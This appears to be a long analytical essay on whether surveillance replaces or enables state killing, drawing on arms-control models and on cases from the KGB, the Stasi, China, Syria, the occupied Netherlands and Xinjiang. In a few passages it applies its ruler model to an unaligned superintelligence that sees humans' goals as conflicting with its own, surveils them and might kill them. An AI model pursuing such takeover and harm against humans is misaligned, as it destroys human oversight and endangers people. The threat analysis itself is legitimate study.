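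Knowing more about the future could also make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that earlier models predict too many wars because they assume that states know how the balance of power will change. States in its own model have to estimate this from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's argument, which is about uncertainty over whether a rival is secretly arming rather than how strong he will become. A ruler who became better at forecasting might find it worth killing people he would previously have ignored, as in the group of 20,000.

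Containment may also help a ruler find out what others want. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. A hostile state can pretend to be friendly so that others leave it alone, but limited containment reduces what it gains by pretending. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of friendly intentions, and the declining state has less reason to go to war. In this model, preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the other's goals conflict with its own. An unaligned superintelligence might know from the start that most humans' goals conflict with its own, in which case their good behaviour would do little to reassure it.

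### When watching makes killing easier

So far *K* has been fixed, but surveillance can reduce it. Someone who knows where people sleep and who guards them can kill them more easily. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes this problem between states. One state will agree to limit its weapons only if inspections don't leave it too exposed to attack, and the other will agree only if inspections are thorough enough to catch cheating.

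In their model, cheating is not worth it if the state that might arm has enough to lose by being caught. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and *d* the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not succeeded yet. Let *S* be the most the state can lose if the deal ends, *G* its gain from getting the weapons and *c* the cost of trying. Ignoring the discounting of future payoffs, the state keeps to the deal if

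(*a* + *d*(1 − *a*))*S* ≥ *aG* − *c*.

If *a* is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1, monitoring has to detect at least 62.5% of these attempts. The required detection rate rises if weapons are quicker to build or make more difference. In Coe and Vaynman's example, an agreement to have no nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than one that allows a hundred, because secretly building a few would matter more.

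Some weapons are easy to watch from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have watched for this, but Britain did not want them to see how little war material it had.

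The harder requirement is that monitoring must not reveal too much else. If it gives the watcher enough of a military advantage, he will prefer to break the deal and attack. The watched state can therefore safely allow only so much monitoring, and if preventing cheating takes more than that, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. Its dictator, Saddam Hussein, had suspended his programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, though he planned to resume them once other countries lifted their sanctions. He still obstructed inspections. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also managed his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior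 American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Debs and Monteiro argued that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors with enough access could have done so, and that a team did it at modest cost after the invasion. In their view, the United States was uncertain only because Saddam could not safely allow that access, since Washington could not credibly promise not to use what it learned against him. This explains his behaviour convincingly, but nobody can know whether the United States would have accepted a report that Iraq had no programme.

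Suppose that surveillance reduces the cost of killing someone in the model from 100 to 10. The ruler then starts killing at a *p* of about 1 in 110 instead of 1 in 10. If the cost falls below 1, he no longer watches anyone as an alternative to killing them, and surveillance has only helped him prepare to kill. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* similarly argues that small satellites and AI can make it easier to check that a state is keeping an agreement, but also to spy on it, so they do not necessarily make agreements more likely.

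The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The first American proposal would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, and both governments came to think this too dangerous. A later proposal would have given inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Surveillance of people could in principle allow interdiction without screening in the same way, if it raised an alarm when someone began a forbidden act and otherwise revealed nothing about him.

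A state can insist on such limits because it can refuse to be inspected. According to an article in War on the Rocks about verifying AI agreements, some arms control rests partly on each side accepting that the other can hurt it, and a race for AI might offer no similar basis for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. If a superintelligence won such a race, humans might be unable to refuse surveillance or limit what it learned about them. Their safety would then depend on killing them still having drawbacks for the superintelligence that surveillance could not remove.

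## Where surveillance took the place of killing

In theory, rulers kill fewer people when they can watch them easily and reliably. It is harder to show that real rulers have behaved this way, because nobody can observe how the same dictatorship would have acted with better informers. The best evidence comes from comparing dictatorships that organised their secret police differently, and from the Soviet and East German security services of the 1960s to 1980s, which watched many people and killed few.

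### One secret police force or several

Brazil's military government killed about 18 people a year, and Argentina's killed about 1,280. Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police* attributes such differences to how a dictator sets up his security forces. The elite around him might stage a coup, and the population might revolt. To prevent a coup, he wants several rival agencies that watch each other, staffed from a narrow group he trusts. To prevent a revolt, he wants a single agency with recruits and informers from every part of society. He cannot have both, so he chooses according to which threat looks worse when he takes power, and the choice is hard to undo.

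Rival agencies keep information from each other, and officers drawn from one narrow group know little about everyone else. Such agencies cannot tell who is dangerous, so they use violence more widely. Rival agencies also compete to impress the ruler with results. A unified agency with informers everywhere can find the few people it wants and stop them early. Greitens therefore expects a dictator who mainly fears his people to kill fewer of them than one who mainly fears his generals. Greitens (2013) wrote in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, the dissertation behind the book, that in unified agencies "intelligence becomes a substitute for violence".

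Her main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, all anti-communist dictatorships with American backing. The table also includes Chile, which she classifies the same way.

| Country | Security forces | State violence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Rival agencies at first; one coordinating bureau from 1955 | Thousands killed in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades |
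| Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos | Several agencies with nobody coordinating them | Rose steadily |
| South Korea | Rival agencies under Park Chung-hee, unified under Chun Doo-hwan | Rose and fell over time and between regions |
| Chile | Rival agencies until 1977, unified afterwards | High in the early years, then fell |

Taiwan is the most informative of these cases. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists fled there in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war, and about two million refugees from the mainland came too. Chiang believed that communist spies had come with them, and he had no way to check anyone's past. His agents treated any suspicious behaviour as grounds for violence. Greitens found that many of those killed between 1949 and 1955 were the Nationalists' own officials and soldiers. The native Taiwanese suffered less in those years, when a neighbourhood monitoring system tracked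 them individually, though the army had massacred them in 1947. So the same ruler killed more of the group he knew less about, as one would expect if poor information was part of the cause.

The agents also had a financial reason to find spies. A 1950 regulation gave an informer 30% of a convicted spy's confiscated property and set aside another 35% for the people who handled the case. Agents invented cases, including one with 130 defendants. After the party's own intelligence office complained in 1953, the government sent all the property to the treasury and paid smaller rewards. Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, meanwhile merged agencies and put the rest under a National Security Bureau. The merger set off a purge in which at least 60 senior officials of one agency were suspected of spying.

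The theory's claim about inclusion fits Taiwan less well. Native Taiwanese were only 1.3% of generals in the 1960s, well after the worst of the killing. If including them in the security forces helped, it must have helped at lower levels, through ordinary recruits, party branches and informers.

Some reviewers doubt that the structure of the police makes the difference. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book, Van Jackson suggests that an effective agency may simply frighten people out of opposing the ruler, so that he has less opposition to put down. Surveillance would still be replacing killing, but by deterring opponents rather than by identifying them more accurately. Risa Brooks raises a more awkward problem. Communist governments in Eastern Europe prevented coups with centralised forces, so a ruler may seem unworried about coups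 because his unified police are already preventing them. That makes it difficult to say whether the unified police or the lack of worry came first. Joseph Wright points out that almost all of Greitens's dictatorships later became democracies peacefully, which most dictatorships do not.

Reviews in Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017) note that the theory also fits China and North Korea poorly. Greitens suggests that both governments used more violence than they needed to stay in power because they wanted to remake society. She thinks her argument explains everyday repression better than it explains campaigns such as China's Cultural Revolution. Stalin's mass operations would also be such a campaign.

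### Warning talks in the Soviet Union

In 1934 the head of the Soviet secret police, Genrikh Yagoda, said he wanted to prevent crimes instead of reacting to them. His officers lacked the means to do it, and under Stalin prevention came to mean imprisoning or shooting people who might commit a crime. At the end of the 1950s the secret police, now the KGB, revived the idea in a milder form called *profilaktika*, or prophylaxis. *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour* (Harrison, 2015) uses KGB files in Lithuania to describe how it worked. The central files in Moscow are still closed.

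A case usually began when an informer, a tapped telephone or an opened letter gave the KGB a reason to look at somebody. He might have told a joke about the party, repeated something from foreign radio or met foreign sailors without permission. Officers investigated him and checked his record. If he was openly hostile or had offended before, they could have him prosecuted. If this was his first offence and he claimed to be loyal, they called him in for a talk.

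In the talk, officers let the man see how much they knew about his private life. From this he could work out that somebody he trusted had informed on him. The officers did not use violence or treat the talk as an interrogation. He could explain himself, but he had to end by admitting a mistake and promising to change. If he did not, the KGB could have him prosecuted, and could also reach his employer, landlord and children's teachers. In about two fifths of cases nationally, members of the public took part, sometimes at a meeting of the man's workmates.

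The KGB often kept watching people after its officers had spoken to them. The Hoover Institution describes the case of a man named Aulas, who had joked about the party and made comparisons with the United States. He said he only wanted to entertain people and promised to behave differently. The officers who spoke to him recommended no further surveillance, but their superior ordered a year of it. From 1972 the KGB could also issue a formal warning, which went on file and, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, could later be used as evidence in court.

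The KGB did not much mind what people like Aulas thought, as long as they kept it to themselves. This helped it get around the dictator's dilemma, because it could see how people behaved even if fear hid what they thought. Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2024), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*, found that by the 1970s officers were writing less about re-educating offenders and more about the effect of "unhealthy" remarks on the people who heard them. They also cite the historian Edward Cohn, who compares the system to "broken windows" policing, in which the police pursue petty offences so that other people don't think nobody cares.

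Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, reported the results to the party leadership in October 1975 in *Some Results of the Preventative-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs*. The table gives the report's main figures.

| People | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished for crimes against the state | 5,413 | 3,251 | 2,456 | 2,423 |
| Of these, for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda | 1,601 | 502 | 381 | 348 |
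| Warned | No central count | No central count | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| Punished after an earlier warning | No central count | No central count | 100 | 50 |

From 1967 to 1974 the KGB warned 25 people for each one it punished. Only 150 of the about 121,000 people it warned, or roughly 1 in 800, were later punished. According to a report from Lithuania, only nine of the 885 people the KGB had spoken to over 18 months needed a second warning.

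Nazrullaeva and Harrison think this would be a creditable record even if the KGB missed many repeat offenders and exaggerated its success. But the figures don't show how many people would have offended without a warning, and officers chose to talk to people who seemed less dangerous. For illustration, if 1 in 10 would otherwise have ended up in court, the talks prevented about 12,000 prosecutions in eight years. If 1 in 400 would have, they prevented about 150. Both rates are invented, and Andropov's report has no evidence that helps to choose between them.

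The trend over time is not much help either. The number of people punished fell by 40% between the first two periods, when nobody was counting warnings centrally. It hardly changed between the last two, though warnings rose by 8%. Some of the early fall may have come from the KGB warning people it would previously have prosecuted. If so, warnings replaced prison sentences rather than executions, since very few of the people in the table would have faced execution even in 1959.

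The police also watched people they might once have ignored, as the model of watching and killing would predict. In the Lithuanian files from the late 1950s, many reports concern priests, former prisoners and schoolchildren handing out leaflets. The youngest person whose age was recorded was 11, and one report describes a group aged seven to 14. By the 1970s, most of the people warned had nothing in their past to mark them as enemies, and more of them than before belonged to the Communist Party.

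The KGB's handling of a protest in 1972 is better evidence than its statistics. After a young man burned himself to death in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas, more than 3,000 people demonstrated over two days. Police arrested 400 on the first day and beat many on the second, but killed nobody. About 40 people were formally punished, mostly with 10 to 15 days in the cells, and eight went to prison for between one and three years. The KGB gave most of the others warning talks, though many students also lost their college places. There were small incidents in other towns, but no more mass disorder. Ten years earlier, in the Russian city of Novocherkassk, the same post-Stalin state had shot strikers in the street. Two protests are too few to show that better police work made the difference, but Kaunas shows that a government could put down a large protest without killing anyone.

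Harrison attributes the effect of the talks mainly to fear, and people were afraid partly because of what the secret police had done under Stalin. A man who had grown up in the 1930s or 1940s already knew what "more severe measures" might mean. If so, the KGB's mild methods depended on earlier killing, and it is unclear how well they would have worked for a ruler who had never killed anybody.

People who kept speaking out after warnings could still die in prison. The poet Yuri Galanskov, jailed in 1967 for editing an underground magazine, died on a prison operating table at 33. According to accounts that reached the West and appeared in Time magazine, the prison had refused to treat his bleeding ulcers.

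### The Stasi

From 1962 East Germany's leaders encouraged suspended sentences, public censure and hearings before workplace "conflict commissions" as alternatives to prison, but they did not adopt the KGB's warning talks. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, backed up these measures and was much larger relative to population than the KGB. Greitens calculated the number of residents per member of the security services in several dictatorships.

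| Security service | Residents per member |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 5,830 |
| Nazi Germany, about 1940 (Gestapo) | 2,000 |
| Philippines under Marcos | 1,120 |
| East Germany, officers only | 166 |
| East Germany, including informers | 67 |
| Taiwan | 132 |
| North Korea, officers only | 124 |
| North Korea, including informers, 2012 | 40 |

East Germany had about 16 million people, so its ratios imply nearly 100,000 officers, and about 240,000 people when informers are included. The informers were mostly ordinary people who reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. When the files opened in 1992, some people who read theirs found that their husband or wife had informed on them.

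The best-known use of this network was *Zersetzung* ("decomposition" or "corrosion"). The Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, set out the method in a secret directive in January 1976. Officers opened a file on a suspect and used informers to learn about his work, marriage, health and friendships. They looked for weak points and wrote a plan for him. It might include spreading rumours that mixed truth and falsehood, sending anonymous letters to his wife, or arranging for him to fail at work. Against a group, officers could make its members suspect each other of being informers. The informers then reported how the target was coping, and the officers adjusted the plan. They could close the case once he had given up politics, left the country or lost the friends he worked with.

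Someone who kept losing jobs and friends might never discover that the state was responsible, and if he said so, he could sound paranoid. He had no sentence to appeal and no trial for foreign newspapers to report. This made the method safer for the Stasi than imprisoning him. The method required detailed knowledge of a person's life, so it is a clear case of information replacing open force. But that knowledge also allowed the Stasi to do so much damage.

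The network harmed people who were never its targets. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch measured some of this harm. The Stasi's regional offices differed in how heavily they recruited informers, so the economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would have been misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or poor. After German reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. A terror like Stalin's would surely have left East Germans worse off, but the study cannot test this because it only compares more surveillance with less.

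East Germany did not give up killing altogether. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, many of them shot by guards as they tried to leave. These shootings were a form of interdiction, and they show that stopping an act in time can mean killing somebody. The state carried out its last execution in 1981, when it killed Werner Teske, a Stasi officer who had thought about defecting to the West.

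### Why the killing fell

Soviet rulers stopped killing on a large scale several years before the KGB adopted its system of warnings. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors had his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot before the end of the year. From then on, the losers of leadership struggles usually survived. Nikita Khrushchev gave his defeated rivals minor posts in 1957, and he retired on a pension when his colleagues removed him in 1964. These men had watched Stalin kill people in their position, so each had a personal interest in keeping the secret police from shooting people freely again.

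The decision to adopt prophylaxis was also largely political. Nazrullaeva and Harrison connect it with a 1958 Supreme Court review, which found that too many prosecutions lacked evidence of hostile intent, and with the appointment of a milder KGB head that December. Neither the review nor the appointment gave the police better information.

In the Baltic republics, the police first used warnings on people the government had already decided to spare. The government had chosen not to imprison all the Catholic priests, and it later had to live with former guerrillas who came out of the forests and prisoners returning from Siberia. It needed to watch these people because it had left them alive, whereas in other cases a ruler might stop killing because surveillance made it unnecessary.

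These governments also had fewer dangerous enemies than before. By the 1960s the guerrilla war in Lithuania was over, and earlier deportations and executions had removed many of the people most likely to resist. Taiwan's Nationalists had finished the worst of their purges by the time their reformed agencies were working well. These governments may have killed fewer people later partly because they had already killed or frightened the most likely targets.

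Foreign opinion probably mattered more in East Germany than in Greitens's cases. The United States pressed Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea to reduce abuses, yet violence fell in Taiwan and rose in the Philippines, so American pressure alone cannot explain the difference. East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition and Western trade, and in August 1975 it signed the Helsinki accords, which included promises on human rights. Mielke issued his directive on *Zersetzung* five months later. The Stasi may have preferred covert harassment to prison because harassment was much easier to deny than a trial. Foreign opinion explains less about killing, which was already rare.

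Fear among the leaders and concern about foreign opinion gave these governments more reason to avoid killing, while the defeat of armed opponents made any one person less likely to be a threat. Informers made watching more reliable. In the earlier model, all of these changes favour containment, but they happened too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed. The evidence that surveillance helped these governments stay in power for decades without returning to mass killing is much stronger than the evidence that it led them to stop.

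A ruler with a dense network of informers may still kill. North Korea has the most watchers per head in Greitens's table, yet in Feaver and colleagues' roundtable Jackson counts more than 300 executions, mostly of senior officials, in roughly the first six years of Kim Jong Un's rule. In Taiwan, too, much of the early killing was of the regime's own people, and the last person East Germany executed worked for the Stasi. Insiders are the greater danger to a ruler, and they may know how to avoid the surveillance because they help to run it.

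## Where surveillance guided arrests and killing

The KGB and the Stasi watched a great many people and killed few, and for them surveillance may have been a substitute for killing. But surveillance can also lead to more killing, because a government that learns who its opponents are and where they live can arrest or kill people it would otherwise have missed. There is evidence of this from China, Syria and the German-occupied Netherlands, among other places, though much of it concerns arrests rather than deaths.

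### Arrests in Chinese counties

A dictator who can't tell which of his critics are dangerous can still make most of them less angry by building clinics and paying pensions. Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that surveillance gives the dictator a cheaper option. Xu divides discontented citizens into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A successful protest needs both. Benefits for everybody won't win over the radicals, but they keep the moderates at home. If the dictator can identify the radicals, he can arrest them instead and spend less on the moderates' support. Coercion aimed at chosen individuals is called targeted repression.

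Xu expects stable dictatorships to make little use of mass violence or of paying off the radicals one by one. Payoffs are expensive, and the radicals may take the money and protest anyway. Mass violence can provoke a backlash, bring foreign sanctions, damage the economy and split the ruling elite. The theory therefore covers dictatorships that are already fairly secure and have no great natural wealth to hand out.

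An invented example shows how the choice between arrests and public spending depends on what the police know. Suppose a county has ten radicals, each arrest costs the local government 5, and keeping the moderates quiet with public spending, such as a new clinic, costs 500. If the police know who the radicals are, arresting them all costs 50. If only one in 20 of the people they arrest is a radical, catching all ten takes 200 arrests and costs 1,000, so the government would rather build the clinic. The two options cost the same when one in ten of the people arrested is a radical.

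Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase linked databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added tools for monitoring websites. The police also kept a list of people who might cause trouble. If a petitioner on this list booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop him. This interdiction did not require killing anyone. The second phase added street cameras.

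Because counties received the system at different times, Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in counties that had finished their systems with changes over the same years in counties that had not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, but it is reliable only if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. For the first phase, Xu counted about 40 prefectures (each a group of counties) as finished by 2005 because the ministry gave them awards for their work in 2006. The other 280 or so finished later.

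After 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts was 11.6% higher in the early counties than the comparison would predict. A second model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6%. The two methods tend to err in opposite directions, so Xu treats the results as upper and lower bounds. The increase could include money for fighting ordinary crime, but it does not come from buying the surveillance system, since the central government paid for most of that. Police forces that won awards may also have been so ambitious that they would have asked for bigger budgets anyway, but spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2006.

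The second phase allows a more direct measure of repression. About 660 pilot counties finished camera systems in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners in each county using records from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an American government body that collects reports from human rights organisations. The cameras led the average pilot county to detain about 0.1 more activists a year, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average county detained only 0.13 a year. Across all the pilot counties, the increase comes to roughly 60 extra detentions a year, counting only cases that outsiders heard about.

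When Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where the police arrest far more activists than elsewhere, the main estimate changed little, but the estimate from the second model fell by half. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than other counties. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which.

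Surveillance also went with smaller benefits for everyone else. The table gives Xu's main estimates.

| Measure | Phase | Estimated effect of surveillance on a county |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | First | 29 million yuan more |
| Welfare spending | First | 31 million yuan less |
| Agriculture spending | First | 10 million yuan less |
| Education spending | First | No clear change |
| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4% fewer |
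| Grain output | Second | 4.7% less |
| Pupils in primary and middle schools | Second | No clear change |

Welfare spending and public services still grew in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than in the others. The reduction in benefits was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so Xu thinks officials were not just moving money from one budget to the other. They seem to have decided they could spend less on keeping people content. The crop figures are less convincing. Xu treats them as a sign of how much support farmers received, but pilot counties might also have been building on farmland faster than others. Xu's controls for population and industry only partly account for this.

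Neither of Xu's measures of repression counts deaths. In these counties surveillance replaced public spending, and there was little political killing for it to replace. With surveillance, the police arrested some people whom the government would previously have left alone while it bought off the moderates around them. That fits the earlier model of screening, in which better information leads a ruler to use coercion against threats he used to ignore.

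The punishment need not be violent. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004 and gave officials their names in an easily searchable program. These voters' earnings later fell by 5%, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Xu also suggests that early arrests can stop protests before they grow, making a violent crackdown less necessary. Xu cites a comparison of Bulgaria and Iraq, which found that Bulgaria's security service moved from mass repression to surveillance and selective arrests because it had more detailed information about citizens. So surveillance could lead to more arrests and fewer deaths in the same country, but the Chinese figures can't be used to test this.

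### Digital repression and violence across dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examined whether digital repression affects how much governments torture and kill. It could reduce violence by preventing protests that governments would otherwise crush by force. But it could also increase violence by helping governments find their opponents, since attacking a few chosen people is less likely to turn everyone else against them.

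Their index of digital repression combines six ratings by country experts, covering how much a government censors, monitors or shuts down social media, replaces it with platforms the government controls, and filters or shuts down the internet. Their measure of violence combines expert ratings of torture and political killings. Using data from 2001 to 2017, they tested whether dictatorships that increased their digital repression from one year to the next also became more violent. Looking only at changes prevents governments that have always been brutal from distorting the result.

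Frantz and colleagues found that violence increased along with digital repression, even when they adjusted for each government's technical capacity and its citizens' online activity, and when they excluded civil wars and the years in which regimes collapsed. Earlier digital repression also helped predict later violence, but earlier violence did not help predict later digital repression. They concluded that digital repression complements violence.

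This is weaker evidence about surveillance than it first appears. Only one of the six ratings is about monitoring, and all six rise and fall together so closely that the index can't separate watching people from censoring them. The timing helps to rule out the idea that violence comes first, but a crisis might still lead a government to block websites and torture prisoners without one causing the other. Experts who have just seen a government attack demonstrators may also judge its internet policies more harshly.

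The measure of violence also combines killing and torture, so killing could have stayed the same while torture increased. The main example that Frantz and colleagues give involves arrests, not killing or torture. Egypt's government put spying software on dissidents' phones, which let it read their emails and see whom they had been in touch with, and it arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

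Comparing one year with the next could also miss a slower effect in the other direction, since methods like the KGB's took years to develop. In the same study, a one-point rise in the digital repression index lowers the chance that a dictatorship faces a protest the following year by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58%, and a government that faces fewer protests has fewer occasions to shoot protesters.

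### Targeted killing in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government controlled most internet access through a state-owned provider and could cut it off in particular provinces or nationwide. It also used commercial spyware and detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords. In *Repression Technology*, a study of how this control affected whom the government killed, Gohdes (2020) argues that such a government must either leave the internet on, so it can read what people write and find particular opponents, or turn it off, so opponents find it harder to organise. Turning it off also means the government loses information about its opponents and kills less selectively.

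*Information Control & State Repression* (Gohdes 2014) presented early results and explained the method. Each of Syria's 14 provinces had a rating of full, frequent, sporadic or no internet access between June 2013 and April 2014, with separate ratings for fixed lines and two kinds of mobile connection. These ratings measure internet access, not surveillance. Gohdes assumes that the government learned more about people when they could get online.

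Gohdes took her data on deaths from a database of 191,369 documented killings between March 2011 and April 2014. She classed a killing as targeted if the record mentioned details such as arrest, torture, execution or tied hands, and as untargeted if it mentioned shelling or bombing or if the victim was a child. She used machine learning to help sort about 60,000 of the records.

Many deaths never reached the database, and an internet shutdown could make this worse by preventing witnesses from reporting them. Researchers can use the overlap between separate lists of victims to estimate how many deaths are missing. Suppose two independent lists each name 100 people, and 50 are on both. Each list includes half of the people on the other, so it probably includes about half of all victims. The true number is then about 200, although the two lists together name only 150.

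About a quarter of killings were targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

Because these are proportions, they do not show whether surveillance led to more deaths. For example, the army could single out and kill 25 people in each of two provinces. If it also killed 75 people by shelling in the connected province and 250 in the disconnected one, targeted killings would make up 25% of the total in the first and 9% in the second. This would match Gohdes's result, even though being able to read people's messages had not led the army to target any more people.

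The shelling may well explain part of the difference. Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes (2020), in *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression*, describe a later analysis of more than 65,000 lethal attacks on civilians by government forces between 2013 and 2015. Shutdowns were more common in areas the opposition controlled, and there they coincided more often with indiscriminate offensives. Damascus and Latakia, which mostly stayed online, were government strongholds. An army has good reasons not to shell a city it holds, regardless of what it can monitor online. If commanders cut the internet because they were about to attack, the planned attack caused both the shutdown and the untargeted deaths.

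Another of Gohdes's findings is harder to explain this way. According to her 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief about her book, digital surveillance mattered less where the government had traditional intelligence from people on the ground. We would expect this if information made the difference, because a government that already has informers in a town learns less from reading residents' messages. So there is fairly good evidence that surveillance helped Assad's forces choose individual victims, but it's much less clear that it led them to kill more people in total.

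Governments that want to kill many people quickly may even prefer to do without the information surveillance provides. When protests spread across Iran in November 2019, the government cut off access to the global internet and its forces shot protesters and bystanders. Amnesty International later spent six months identifying details of more than 304 people the forces had killed. The shutdown kept witnesses from showing the violence to the outside world, and even after it ended, some deleted their videos because they feared arrest. Gohdes also finds that national internet shutdowns are associated with higher levels of state violence worldwide.

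### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

Records of where people live can make killing more thorough. During the Second World War, Germany and its collaborators killed about 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Dutch local authorities had long kept detailed population registers that recorded religion as well as addresses. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, had designed an identity card that was very difficult to forge. Officials in Amsterdam drew a map of the city with one dot for every ten Jews.

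The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson argued in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) that these records contributed to the high death rate. The police learned from the registers whom to look for and where, and the identity cards made it harder to live under a false name. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry but destroyed only a small part of it, and the deportations had begun the previous July.

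The registers can't explain the whole difference, because the other two countries had lists as well. The Paris police used a card index of Jews to plan their largest round-up, in July 1942. They set out to arrest about 27,000 people but caught only about 13,000, partly because word of the plan had leaked and people with somewhere to go could escape.

Historians also point to differences in who governed each country. The Netherlands had a civilian occupation government in which the SS was powerful, while the German army administered Belgium. In France the Germans relied heavily on the police of the Vichy government, which became less cooperative after the round-ups of 1942 caused public protests. Many Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants who distrusted the authorities and hid early. In the Netherlands, large networks for hiding people formed only in 1943, after the Germans had deported tens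 of thousands of Jews.

Survival also varied a good deal within the Netherlands, although the same registration system covered the whole country. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Marnix Croes, 2006) used this variation to argue that most of the usual national explanations were inadequate. *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (Robert Braun, 2016) found that Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near churches of the local religious minority, such as Catholic churches in Protestant areas. The registers probably raised the death toll, but nobody can say by how much.

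The occupiers counted every Jew as an enemy regardless of what he had done, much as Stalin's police treated Poles in the national operations. More accurate records therefore could not have spared any of these victims, and could only have helped the police find Jews they would otherwise have missed.

### Suspects chosen by software

In Xinjiang, a region of western China, the authorities used surveillance data to decide who belonged in the target group. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and home visits. Most of the people it has flagged are Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers use to report to the platform and analysed its code in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

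The app directed officers' attention to 36 types of people. Officers were to investigate residents who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their front door, had little contact with neighbours or enthusiastically collected money for mosques. The app also flagged 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Nearly all of this behaviour was legal, and very little of it had an obvious connection with violence.

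A system like this can flag more people as it collects more kinds of data, because each new warning sign gives a harmless person another chance to match one. Suppose there are 36 signs, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless people, independently of the others. About 30% of harmless people would match at least one. These figures are invented, but they show why collecting more data doesn't always narrow a search. Whether it does depends on how much evidence the police require before they act.

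In Xinjiang, the authorities required very little to detain someone. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police bulletins as the *China Cables*. According to one bulletin, the surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, together about two thirds of those flagged. Another bulletin covered about 1.8 million people who had used a file-sharing app called Zapya. The platform picked out some 40,000 of them, and police had orders to investigate each one and send anyone they could not clear to the camps.

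A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch described in 2020, mentions terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of them. The Chinese government has called the camps vocational training centres that prevent extremism, and said at the end of 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. People have died in custody, but the evidence from Xinjiang mainly shows mass detention. There is no sign that the authorities used the platform to select people for execution on a large scale.

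In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used software called Lavender to select people to bomb in Gaza, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored residents on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers are right, surveillance data removed a limit on the killing, because the army no longer had to wait for people to find each target by hand.

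### What was different where surveillance replaced killing

The KGB could summon or arrest the people it watched. In Syria, digital surveillance mattered most where the government had few people on the ground. It could identify opponents there but could not send officers to arrest them, so it had fewer ways to stop them without killing them. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, Israel was in the same position in much of Gaza. This is the position of the ruler in the earlier model who can screen but not interdict.

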